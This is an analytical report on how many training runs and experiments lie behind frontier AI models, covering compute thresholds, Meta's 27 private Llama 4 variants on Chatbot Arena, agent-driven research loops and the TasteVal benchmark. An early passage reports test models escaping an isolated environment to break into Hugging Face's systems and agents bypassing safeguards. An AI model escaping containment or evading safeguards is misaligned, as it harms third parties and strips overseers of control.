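A table of releases omits large training runs that never led to a release. Outsiders usually hear of such a run only if the developer announces the model early or an employee talks to a journalist, so the number of known cases is a minimum.

A list of releases leaves out abandoned training runs, which can use as much compute as successful ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the clearest candidate for such a run. While Meta was still training the model, Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) later mentioned reports that Meta had discussed dropping Behemoth in favour of a closed model.

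Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was likely an attempt at GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023, so the model was probably renamed. If it had been released as GPT-5, the series would have reached that number six months sooner with the same training runs.

Other models reached the public late. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold, Axios reports. OpenAI had disclosed in July 2026 that models it was still testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In the autumn it paused training on its latest models after reports that agents had bypassed safeguards. So at any given moment a developer has probably trained more models than it has released, but some of the unreleased ones are only delayed.

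OpenAI's 9 to 13 full-scale pretraining runs produced 21 releases, or about one run for every two releases. If OpenAI also abandoned one run for every run that succeeded, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3, the total would be 18 to 26, or about one per release. These cases therefore don't suggest that many full-scale runs lie behind each release. OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute budget sets a looser limit, with room for at most 11 more runs of GPT-4.5's size.

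The ratio is probably much higher for post-training, where a developer can do several full-length runs, as the Allen Institute did when fine-tuning Olmo 3. OpenAI has not published a count of such runs for any GPT model.

### How many models pass 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risks. About a dozen developers, including OpenAI, have trained models at this scale. OpenAI had trained eight of the 33, Google six and Anthropic five. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached the threshold.

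To find candidates, its researchers searched recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the models with the top benchmark scores, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. They then estimated the compute used to train each one. They calculated it from the number of parameters and training tokens if the developer had published both, and for some other models they multiplied the number of chips by the length of training.

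For many closed models, they had only benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute they knew, and read off the compute that matched the closed model's score. They used the median across benchmarks as their estimate. When they tested the method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They didn't use it for reasoning models, which can score higher by working longer on each answer.

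Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. The list also has separate entries for o1 and o3, although both probably started from an existing base model, so it isn't strictly a count of pretraining runs.

Only two models on the list exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The second is doubtful, because the range for Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. GPT-4.5 is missing because its benchmark scores pointed to only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The middle estimate of the cluster that trained it gives a different answer. With 185 million GPU-hours and 23% utilization,

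185 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.23 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The number of models above 10²⁶ in mid-2025 was therefore somewhere between one and three.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had projected about 10 such models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The projection assumed that compute for the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year and that compute for other models would be distributed below that level in roughly the historical pattern. It then counted how many models passed the threshold. Unlike the list, it treated a base model and everything post-trained from it as one model.

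Growth was slower at first than projected. Going from three models to ten by the end of 2025 would have required seven more in about half a year, but in September 2025 Epoch AI noted that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The projection assumed that large runs would keep growing, but for a time developers got better returns from post-training smaller models, as with GPT-5.

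OpenAI returned to large training runs in 2026. Even at the speed of Nvidia's older H100 and 23% utilization, 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 51 days, so GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly above that threshold. GPT-5.5 may be too. Adding both to the earlier total gives at most five models. The projection's conservative scenario of about ten models by 2027 would require at least five more from other companies or unannounced OpenAI bases, and the median scenario would require 25 more.

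### What passes between laboratories

GPT-6.2 Astra builds on work from outside OpenAI as well as on OpenAI's own earlier models. GPT-1 already used the transformer, a design that researchers at Google had published in 2017. A new pretraining run usually starts from random parameters, so a model inherits little directly from its predecessor's parameters. Developers reuse the recipe, the data, and text written by earlier models, all of which can come from another company.

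Designs pass most visibly between open models, such as from Llama to Qwen and from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2. Ideas also spread from closed models, because researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and sometimes knowing that something works is enough. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

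Training one model on another's outputs can transfer abilities that took a long search to produce. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved only 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens can be enough for this kind of training, whereas pretraining takes trillions.

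The resulting model draws on work by four companies. Its parameters came from Alibaba, whose Qwen series began with Meta's architecture, and its reasoning examples came from DeepSeek, which had followed OpenAI's lead. A count of Qwen releases would leave out most of that history.

Borrowing like this doesn't replace a company's own experiments. Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation together can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final runs. The leaders borrow too, since they read academic papers and can study DeepSeek's open models as easily as anyone else. OpenAI publishes too little about GPT-6 for outsiders to tell how much of its recipe came from elsewhere.

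OpenAI has also shut down a line of models, its video generator Sora, which Brockman described to Kantrowitz as a different branch of technology from the GPT models. The company didn't have enough compute for both, but it is continuing the research for use in robots.

The number of trials that can inform a series of models has grown much faster than the series itself. Another company's experiments can improve the next pretraining run in a series without adding a run to it. Epoch AI estimates that by May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP. Hundreds or thousands of smaller runs may have preceded each one. If the nine established and probable runs are correctly identified, GPT-6.2 Astra's base is still only eight pretraining runs after GPT-1.

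## Llama 4: choosing among 27 variants on a public leaderboard

A developer that post-trains one base model in several ways has to choose which version to release, and outsiders rarely see the rejected versions. Llama 4, a family of open models that Meta released in April 2025, is a partial exception. In the weeks before the release, Meta tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on which of two models gave the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified these models and studied how much such testing can raise a developer's score. Singh, Nan and several co-authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

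### How votes become a score

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, reads two anonymous answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. By spring 2025 the site had collected about 3 million votes. Ranking by win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β such that

chance that model i beats model j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

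A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a more readable scale:

Arena score = 1000 + (400 ÷ ln 10) × β ≈ 1000 + 174β

A model 400 points ahead of another should win 91% of their contests. With a 100-point lead it should win 64%, and with a 10-point lead, 51.4%.

The score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Against opponents of equal strength, the standard error of β is 2 ÷ √votes, so the standard error of the score is about 347 ÷ √votes. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points.

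### The private models

Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena, the group that ran the site, let developers submit unreleased models under codenames. The site collected votes on a model until its rating settled or the developer withdrew it. LMArena then shared the score and up to 20% of the votes with the developer, and removed the model from the site. The public leaderboard showed scores only for released models.

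To find the private models, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025, using a program that prompted each model to identify itself. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so these contests did not affect the rankings. Models with 27 codenames, including "kronus", "gaia" and "unicorn-engine-4", identified themselves as Llama or as coming from Meta. Google had 10 private models, Amazon had 7, and academic groups had none. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

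A model's answer about who made it can be wrong, so a few attributions may be mistaken. Another 14 private models gave no answers that identified their makers, and some of those could be Meta's too. The codenames don't show how many of the 27 shared a base model. Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and may have tested variants of both. Nine of the 27 gave almost identical introductions, which suggests that at least those nine had similar post-training or instructions.

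Google may have tested variants in parallel before that. One of its Gemini models took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and a different Gemini model regained the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues think a company could hardly do this without testing several candidates at once.

### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good, with a true score of 1400, and that each receives 3,000 votes. Their measured scores still differ, because different people ask different questions and vote differently. With a standard error of 6.3 points, about two-thirds of the scores fall between 1394 and 1406. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so

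winner's measured score ≈ 1400 + 2.0 × 6.3 ≈ 1413

The developer has gained 13 points without improving the model. Singh and colleagues use a simpler approximation, standard error × √(2 ln N) for N variants, which gives 16 points but slightly overestimates the gain when N is small.

The inflation depends more on the number of votes than on the number of variants:

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Average inflation, best of 27 |
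|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 2,000 | 7.8 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7 |

Meta's variants probably received very different numbers of votes. The program recorded 73 replies about identity from "kronus" but only one each from two of the "unicorn-engine" models. Scores based on fewer votes vary more, so a briefly tested variant is more likely to come first by luck.

Votes cast after the release are not subject to this selection, so they move the score back towards its true value. If the site also keeps the old votes, 13 points of inflation shrink to about 8 after 2,000 new votes and about 1 after 27,000.

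LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the inflation at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above would give 14, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone can add.

### Submitting the same model twice

Singh and colleagues also tested the leaderboard by submitting Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice in March 2025, without telling the operators that the two entries were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

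LMArena objected that the paper left out the margins of error, which were ±27 for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard errors were about 14 and 10 points, and two identical models would often differ by 17 points. The experiment is good evidence that the scores are noisy, but it doesn't show that the site calculated them wrongly. The margins suggest that real scores can be considerably noisier than those in the 3,000-vote example. With a standard error of 14, the best of 27 equal models would gain 28 points.

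In a second test, the researchers submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the margins of error were similar to those in the first test, the 38-point gap is a little over two standard deviations, so the versions probably did differ in quality, though perhaps by less than 38 points.

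### When the variants really differ

The sharpest dispute was over a simulation of variants with different true scores. Singh and colleagues drew scores for 1 to 50 variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, took the highest, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions. In the main text they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but in an appendix they report a gain of 50 points from testing 20.

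These figures imply different spreads. The best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above, so the standard deviation would have to be 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. For 27 variants, the expected gain would be 130 points with the larger standard deviation and 54 with the smaller. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the result came entirely from the spread the researchers had chosen.

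They also objected that the simulation treated real differences between variants as measurement error. In their view, one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. This is a fair point. If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant received 3,000 votes, the top variant would score about 42 points above the average, and about 38 of those points would reflect real differences.

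However, they would be real only as a measure of what Arena voters prefer. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, drawing 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples from Arena contests. On a set of 500 difficult Arena questions, the win rate against one of Meta's older models rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the large gain did not carry over. LMArena pointed out that another AI model had judged the 500 answers, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have responded.

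Private testing can give developers training data as well as scores. Cohere's share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% with one private variant to 19.4% with three.

### The released Maverick came 32nd

Meta announced Llama 4 with a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which ranked second. The downloadable version was a different model. It ranked 32nd when the leaderboard's operators added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

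Luck in the voting can't explain a fall of 30 places. In the tests of Cohere's models, other models were about four points apart on average. If the spacing was similar near the top, 30 places would be well over 100 points, several times the inflation that measurement error would produce. The two versions of Maverick must have differed substantially in how they answered.

Presentation was part of the difference. When the site adjusted its scores for the length and formatting of answers, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth. Its other advantages with voters may have come from tuning that the adjustment doesn't capture. The downloadable model was still fairly strong, ranking 15th of 101 models at its release on Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines results from many benchmarks.

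The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the model as a chat-optimized version that also did well on the leaderboard (The Verge Today, *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*). The rules did not expressly forbid customized models (Heise, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*), and Meta had labelled this one experimental.

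Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Choosing a different variant for each benchmark makes a model family look better than any single member. It also means we can learn less about the released model from the 27 tests. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they could not tell whether the experimental Maverick was the best of the 27 or whether the downloadable version was among them. The votes may have affected Meta's announcement more than the model it released to the public.

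### What the operators changed

In their first reply to the paper, the operators said they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, which stops developers from reporting their highest private score. Willison found this reply disappointing. Under this rule, a developer can still test many variants and release the one that scored highest.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing was open to everyone. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena answered that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025 alone. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not been clear.

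LMArena also said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The site, now called Arena, has since dropped the ten-model condition. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), any score that includes votes from before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that launches a model early on the site must also confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release. This requirement addresses the confusion over Maverick more directly than the preliminary label does.

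Arena did not adopt two stronger measures that Singh and colleagues had asked for: publishing the score of every private variant, and limiting each developer to a fixed number of them, such as three at a time. Meanwhile, Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

### Cheap variants, scarce votes

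Developers can produce so many candidates at this stage because post-training reuses the base model, which takes a lot of compute to train. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of what Meta disclosed, describes light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light preference optimization. For the larger Olmo 3 Think model, running the preference optimization stage 27 times would take about 18,000 GPU-hours, less than 2% of the GPU-hours used in the final pretraining run. A full round of reinforcement learning for each variant would take much more.

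Telling the variants apart is harder. Giving 3,000 votes to each of 27 models takes 81,000 votes, and each score still has a standard error of 6.3 points. A 5-point gap between two variants changes the outcome of fewer than one contest in a hundred. For that gap to equal two standard errors of the difference between their scores, each variant would need about 39,000 votes. All 27 would need more than a million, a third of the votes Chatbot Arena collected in its first two years.

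## Automated research: AI agents that run and select experiments

Ranking Llama 4's variants took thousands of human votes. A pretraining experiment is easier to judge, because a program can measure the model's loss in seconds. An AI agent can therefore propose a change, test it and decide whether to keep it, with nobody watching. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, built a small public system for doing this called *autoresearch* (2026).

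### How autoresearch works

The system has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the score, and nobody changes it. The second is the training script, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third holds instructions in plain English, which the user writes. The agent then repeats a cycle that programmerraja, in *Autoresearch*, breaks down roughly as follows:

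1. Read the instructions and choose a change to try, such as a different number of layers.
2. Edit the training script and save the new version.
3. Train the model for five minutes on one graphics processor.
4. Read the score, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on.
5. If the score improved, keep the new version as the baseline. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
6. Record the result and start again.

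Hugging Face's engineers followed much the same rule for SmolLM3, but much more slowly. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Hugging Face's 100 or so ablations took about 25 days, but even a small one used as much chip time as 3,600 of the agent's runs.

Every run lasts five minutes, whatever the agent has changed. A larger model trains on less text in that time and has to make up for it, so the score depends on efficiency as well as quality. The best recipe also depends on the chip, and Karpathy warns that people with different hardware can't compare their results.

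### About 700 changes, 20 of them kept

In March 2026, Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a 12-layer model from nanochat, his project for training small chatbots. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a 24-layer model. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) reports that this cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is an 11% reduction, or an average of about 0.6% per change.

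At five minutes each, 700 runs take 58 GPU-hours, about a fifth of the compute used in one small ablation at Hugging Face. They would take slightly longer than two days on a single chip, so Karpathy may have used several chips or shorter runs.

The improvements carried over to a model with twice as many layers, but both models were tiny by frontier standards. Karpathy's test also measured the 20 changes together. The loop keeps any change that improves the score in a single run, so a few of the 20 may have been kept by chance.

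Prime Intellect, an AI company, found unhelpful changes of this kind when its agents competed in a public contest to train a small GPT model quickly. It had the agents remove each accepted change in turn, as Hugging Face's guide recommends. In one case, removing the harmful parts and retuning some hyperparameters saved about 20 more training steps. This pruning took about 5% of all the runs.

The share of changes that an agent keeps varies widely. Garry's List gives two other counts for autoresearch, 15 changes kept out of 83 (18%) and 29 out of 276 (11%), compared with 3% in the two-day search. One likely reason is that improvements become harder to find as the recipe gets better, though the setups also differed. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, reported a 19% gain on a model of his own after 37 experiments, according to Kahn.

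The range of changes an agent is allowed to make can matter more than the number it tries. Autoresearch doesn't let the agent change the training data. Shortly before the two-day search, a switch to a different dataset had cut nanochat's time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, more than three times the saving from the agent's 20 changes. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. It made changes to the architecture as well as more tuning, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

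Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to search for good models automatically. Those methods mostly try random variations or use evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy answered that his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up on the internet. An agent that learns from its results should need fewer trials than a method that varies things at random.

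### TasteVal: how well agents choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments compared with people. Its eight research tasks included selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning, and training models to withstand hostile prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison.

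The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts had the same budget and the same AI programmer, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline, and the main measure was

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed

Both figures are the time taken to reach the worse of the two final scores. If an expert took 40 hours to reach that score and a model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then converted the results to the human scale.

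| Who designed the experiments | Experiments proposed per attempt | Compute multiplier | Final improvement (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.6 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Best human experts | 48.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.9 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 44.0 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 22.5 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. Its final solutions were only modestly better than the experts', with 14% more improvement over a simple starting solution (last column).

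The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final improvement has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Recent models have therefore improved much more in how quickly they reach a good solution than in how good their final solution is.

### A better search can have fewer experiments

Opus 5.5 did better than the experts with half as many experiments. But o1 was about 33 times less efficient than Opus 5.5 even though it proposed slightly fewer experiments, so the number of experiments is a poor guide to the quality of a search.

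It isn't a reliable count of training runs either. The experts usually changed one thing per experiment, whereas Claude Fable 5.1, another of the models tested, put several training runs into one experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do its own programming instead of sending instructions to a separate agent, it did about three times as many training runs in the same 40 hours, but its multiplier barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.80.

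Researchers who can confidently predict an experiment's result can skip it and use the compute for one whose result is less certain. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each score. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from assuming that each score would match the previous one and the minimum error possible given random variation.

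Models were worse than people at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a new random seed. Autoresearch has the same weakness, and fixing it would require more runs for each change tested.

The tasks also favour automation, because each has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison had still seen their scores. *TasteVal* doesn't test the choice of research problem. Most of the better solutions combined published methods. None of the 540 AI solutions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither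 did any of the experts' solutions.

### When chips are the limit

A simple formula gives the number of experiments a developer can run:

number of runs = experiment compute ÷ average compute per run

If the chips are already busy and the runs stay the same size, proposing more experiments only makes the queue longer, but proposing better ones can still help. If the Allen Institute had chosen its Olmo 3 experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, it could have reached the same result with 3.0 million GPU-hours of experiments instead of 6.85 million, and experiments would have taken 67% of the total compute instead of 82%. It could also have spent the full 6.85 million GPU-hours and got further, not necessarily with fewer runs. The 2.3 figure comes from tasks on a single chip, so it may not apply to a project of that size.

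Agents can also increase the number of runs by making each one smaller. The compute used for Olmo 3's experiments is enough for 82 million five-minute runs, or about 8,000 runs of 840 GPU-hours, the average in the institute's earlier study. Five-minute runs are useful for tuning a small model, but they can't reveal problems that appear only in long runs or large models, such as the bug that forced Hugging Face to restart SmolLM3.

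In posts that Kahn quotes, Karpathy says he expects frontier laboratories to have a swarm of agents tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger scales. That would add many small runs, but compute would still limit the large ones. Experiments that run at the same time also can't build on each other's results, so doubling the number of chips is not the same as doubling the time, as Jaffe and Sherburn note.

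The cost figures show why compute matters more when agents propose the experiments. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, with only about $100 going to chip time for the experiments. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so the same chip time was more than a third of the total. The other $182 paid for all the AI agents involved, or about $8 per experiment. At the same price per GPU-hour, a run of 840 GPU-hours costs $2,100. If an agent could design and launch such a run for close to $8, chips would account for almost the entire cost.

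When experiments are that expensive, it makes sense for an agent to think longer before each one. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by making Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current one finished first. Its efficiency rose by 38%, although the uncertainty interval includes no gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. With larger experiments, the same amount of thinking would raise the total cost by a much smaller percentage. However, thinking also uses chips, and *TasteVal* doesn't count that use toward the 40-hour budget.

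Researchers' time can be a tighter limit than chips. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Their agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Checking results can also take longer than producing them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ran agents on theoretical problems for a few weeks and estimated that fully reviewing the output would take months. Experiments with a reliable score mostly avoid that delay, which is one reason pretraining research is easier to automate than many other kinds.

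### What the leading laboratories report

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if agents help release models sooner without changing the long-term rate of improvement. The number of experiments the laboratory runs can't be worked out from the 88% figure or Kavukcuoglu's remark.

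OpenAI comes closer to giving a count, though it published only a trend and no absolute number. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose as use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, increased, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew a lot, so the rise can't be attributed to the agents alone.

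Use of the agents has grown much faster than the supply of chips. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Willison noticed a steep rise in late July and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in six months, while OpenAI's total compute spending, growing threefold a year, would grow only 1.7-fold.

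The number of experiments can't grow as fast as spending on agents unless the experiments become much smaller. Much of that spending goes to other work. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents write code, give technical help and monitor runs, while high-level planning is a minimal part of their output. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

In August, OpenAI limited work on Astra to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%. The other models already had a much larger share, so their increase offset about 85% of the decline, and total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready for most of the freed chips, which is a sign of how scarce compute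 is, though the figures don't measure how useful those experiments were.

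## What the cases have in common, and an estimate for a frontier model

When OpenAI moved work on Astra to more secure systems, other experiments quickly used most of the freed chips. A company that always has experiments waiting will run about as many as its compute allows, so its compute budget is a reasonable starting point for estimating the number of runs behind a frontier model. The cases with published counts give some idea of how developers divide their compute.

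| Case | What the figures cover | Number | Experiment compute per unit of final-run compute | Unit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Ablations and one restart | Over 100 ablations | 0.6 | GPU-hours | Post-training, synthetic data |
| Earlier OLMo models | Development runs | 813 | 0.7 to 0.9 | GPU-hours | Post-training |
| Olmo 3 | All development | Unpublished | 4.6 | GPU-hours | Number of runs |
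| Step Law | Search over two hyperparameters | 3,700 | No final run | GPU-hours | Covers one question only |
| MiniMax | A year's R&D compute | Unpublished | 3.4 | Dollars | Cost of one video model |
| Z.ai | A year's R&D compute | Unpublished | 7.1 | Dollars | The company's own hardware |
| OpenAI | R&D compute in 2024 | Unpublished | 9.4 | Dollars | What the money bought |
| GPT series | Releases and pretraining runs | 21 and 9 to 13 | Unknown | Models | Abandoned runs |
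| Llama 4 | Private variants on one website | 27 | Unknown | Models | Variants tested elsewhere |
| autoresearch | One agent's five-minute runs | About 700 | No final run | Runs | Anything larger |

The three cases that give both a number of training runs and their compute used surprisingly similar amounts of compute per run. The average run took about 270 GPU-hours for the Step Law, 840 for the earlier OLMo models, and at most 1,150 for SmolLM3's ablations. Frontier companies may use much larger test runs, since their final runs are hundreds of times larger than SmolLM3's.

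### Why the ratio runs from 0.6 to 9

The gap between SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 is mostly real, and little of it comes directly from the number of stages. Without post-training, Olmo 3's ratio would still be 3.9. The Allen Institute mostly searched more extensively within each stage, while Hugging Face took more of its recipe from other developers.

The remaining gap, between Olmo 3's 4.6 and OpenAI's 9.4, may come mostly from differences in what the two figures count. OpenAI's spending includes synthetic data, and Olmo 3's 4.6 does not. Including it would raise Olmo 3's ratio to about 5.3, measured by energy.

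The price of a GPU-hour matters more. Epoch AI converted GPT-4.5's GPU-hours to dollars at about $2.12 each. At that price, OpenAI's $6.8 billion compute bill for 2024 would have rented 365,000 H100s for the whole year. But Epoch AI later estimated OpenAI's capacity from the electrical power of its data centres, and got the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, the average for the year was about 214,000. OpenAI therefore probably paid well over $2.12 for each hour of H100-equivalent computing, perhaps partly because it still used older chips.

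Counting chip-hours avoids most of this problem:

all compute in 2024 = 214,000 × 8,784 hours ≈ 1.9 billion H100-hours

R&D compute, at 74% of the total ≈ 1.4 billion

final runs = $480 million ÷ $2.12 ≈ 0.23 billion

experiment compute per unit of final-run compute = (1.4 − 0.23) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 5.1

That is close to Olmo 3's ratio with synthetic data included. The match could be partly luck, because the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's chip-hours could easily be off by a factor of 1.7 in either direction. For 2025, the two methods give similar results. OpenAI's $16.3 billion would be enough to rent an average of 880,000 H100s, and the power figures imply about 900,000.

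Growth also inflates a company's yearly ratio. This year's experiments partly serve next year's models, which will have larger final runs. If spending grows by a factor g each year and experiments come L years before the final run they serve, then

ratio for one year = ratio for one model × g^L

With threefold annual growth and a six-month lead, the yearly ratio is 1.7 times too high. OpenAI's ratio for a single model would then be about 3 in chip-hours or 5.4 in dollars. Olmo 3's ratio needs no such correction because its figures cover one project from start to finish.

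Unreleased models can change the ratio even more. Shelving GPT-4.5 would have raised OpenAI's, in dollars, from 9.4 to about 55.

These corrections leave little evidence that a developer's distance from the frontier affects its ratio. The uncorrected ratios rise from MiniMax to Z.ai to OpenAI, as one would expect if leaders need more experiments. But excluding MiniMax's video models raises its ratio to 7.2, and measuring in chip-hours lowers OpenAI's to 5.1, which reverses the order.

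### How much of OpenAI's budget went to test runs

The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute outside final runs in 2024 would pay for about 11 runs the size of GPT-4.5, or 11,000 runs a thousandth of that size. Based on the chip-hour figures, however, this compute was enough for only about six full-size runs. Some of it went to things other than training.

Synthetic data is probably the largest of these. At Olmo 3's ratio, it would have taken 1.2 times the compute of GPT-4.5. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about AI automating its own research, Dean (2025) guessed that OpenAI used an average of 50,000 H100s for synthetic data throughout 2024, which would be 2.4 times GPT-4.5's compute.

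The estimate also subtracts idle chip time and evaluation. Nobody has published OpenAI's idle time, so the 10% to 30% used here is an assumption. For evaluation, the table uses the Allen Institute's range of 10% to 20%, which applied to its post-training work. All amounts are multiples of GPT-4.5's final run, which took about 185 million GPU-hours.
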